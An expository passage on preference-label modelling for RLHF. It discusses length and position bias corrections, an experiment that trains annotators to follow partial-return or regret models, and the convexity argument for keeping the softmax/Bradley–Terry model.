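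Some normative assumptions about preference labels are uncontroversial. A response is no better for appearing first, so if swapping the order changes a choice, the learner can treat the effect as an error. Assumptions about length are harder to justify. Suppose experts assemble pairs of responses they consider equally good, and annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. The developer can then subtract 0.41 from the log-odds of choosing the longer response in other pairs with similar differences in length. This correction depends on the experts' judgment that the extra length had no value, which more annotator choices could not confirm. Developers could also use questions with answers they can check, or ask annotators whether they stand by a choice after learning about the bias. Each approach assumes that some other judgment deserves more trust than the original label.

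### Training annotators to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to change the labels instead of the model. Participants compared short stretches of a vehicle's route through a grid. The researchers first taught them the reward function, in order to check later whether a learner had recovered it.

The softmax rule doesn't specify what quantity people compare in this task. Most work assumes it is partial return, the sum of the rewards along the stretch. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and others proposed regret instead, which is how much total reward the vehicle lost by not making the best possible choices.

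Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. A vehicle starts seven moves from the goal, so the best total is 43. On the first path, it moves three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. The best total it can still reach is 39, so the path's regret is 4. On the second path, it moves three steps towards the goal, for a partial return of −3 and no regret. With β = 1, softmax over partial returns predicts that people choose the first path 88% of the time, while softmax over regret predicts that they choose the second 98% of the time.

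Knox and others found that regret fitted people's preferences better. The distinction largely disappears when annotators compare single chatbot responses, because there are no later steps. It could matter for whole conversations, where a clarifying question gives the user little immediately but may lead to a better answer.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. They showed participants the partial return or regret of each path, trained them to calculate it, or reworded the question. The reworded question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the use of partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the use of regret. The control question was which path the participant preferred. In a follow-up to the training experiment, participants learned the method on one task and then labelled a different one. The final column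 below is the researchers' qualitative judgment of how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour.

| Intervention | Target quantity | Participants (intervention / control) | Labels fit the target model better? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
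| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training on another task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training on another task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly (not significant) | Yes |

Showing people the quantity requires the developer to know the reward already, so it only proves that people can be influenced in this way. Training and rewording are more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training failed to carry over because calculating regret and then learning a second task tired people out. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. Untrained participants' preferences already fitted the regret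 model fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with random teleports, where 10 people saw each question, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people weigh how well each path turned out. Instead, the question significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, in which preferences depend on the quality of the decisions rather than on luck.

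The p-values probably overstate the evidence from the smaller experiments, because the tests treat labels from the same person as independent. If those labels had a correlation of 0.1, 500 labels from ten people would be equivalent to only about 85 independent ones.

### Truer labels or tidier ones

Labels that fit the assumed model better don't necessarily reveal more about what people value. The experiments provide a rare test of this because the researchers knew the true reward. Partial-return training improved the labels' fit but made the learned reward worse, and on another task, regret training led to a better learned reward without improving the fit.

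Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the first result to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns. For example, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change which of two equally long paths has the higher sum, provided neither reaches the goal, so labels that follow the model perfectly can't rule out the new reward. But the addition changes the reward per move from −1 to +1, and a vehicle trained on it would do best to drive around forever.

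Chatbot responses have no true reward to check labels against, so a developer could easily mistake consistent labels for accurate ones. If the guidelines told annotators to choose the longer response whenever they were unsure, their labels would agree more often and a reward model would predict them better. The reward would then reflect the length rule and not the annotators' views.

Training can still make labels more accurate answers to the intended question. For example, annotators who interpret "helpful" differently can judge the same thing if they are asked "Which response is more accurate?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their interventions as changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. That holds in their grid, where participants had been given the values. But if an annotator forms a preference while reading the question, the wording may help create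 that preference. A developer could check for this by asking other people, who have more time and information but haven't had the training, whether they agree with the trained annotators' choices.

### The case for keeping softmax

The practical case for softmax is that it is simple, easy to fit, and already part of systems that work. The fit is easiest when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum w·φ of a response's features φ. For a pair whose features differ by Δφ in favour of the chosen response, the loss is

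log(1 + exp(−w·Δφ))

This function is convex in w, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This guarantee doesn't hold for the weights of a neural network, although the loss is still convex in the reward gaps. The probit link also gives a convex loss, so convexity is a reason to prefer simple curves in general rather than the logistic in particular.

Some of the remedies lose the advantage of a convex loss. If the model allows for random clicks on a share ε of comparisons, the loss becomes −log[ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(w·Δφ)]. This never exceeds −log(ε/2), however wrong the prediction, and a function that levels off like this can't be convex. Estimating a β for each annotator along with w also breaks convexity, because the two are multiplied together. In Kallus's experiments, the method that fits an increasing curve did worse than the smoother version, and Kallus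 attributes this to the first method's rough loss surface.

Developers have trained widely used chatbots on rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, and Frauen and colleagues note that the LM Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) relies on it too. This record of use is good evidence that the fitted rewards are often higher for better responses. It is weaker evidence that the rewards measure quality accurately, because developers also test models in other ways before release and can discard those that behave badly. It does not show that another choice model would have done worse on the same labels.

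A developer can keep softmax and still correct for some biases. Adding a term for which response came first leaves the log-odds linear in the parameters, so with a linear reward the loss stays convex. The same is true of a length correction that the developer has estimated separately, such as the 0.41 from the experts' pairs. These corrections need little computation, but the developer has to collect the extra data and decide which influences on annotators' choices count as mistakes.
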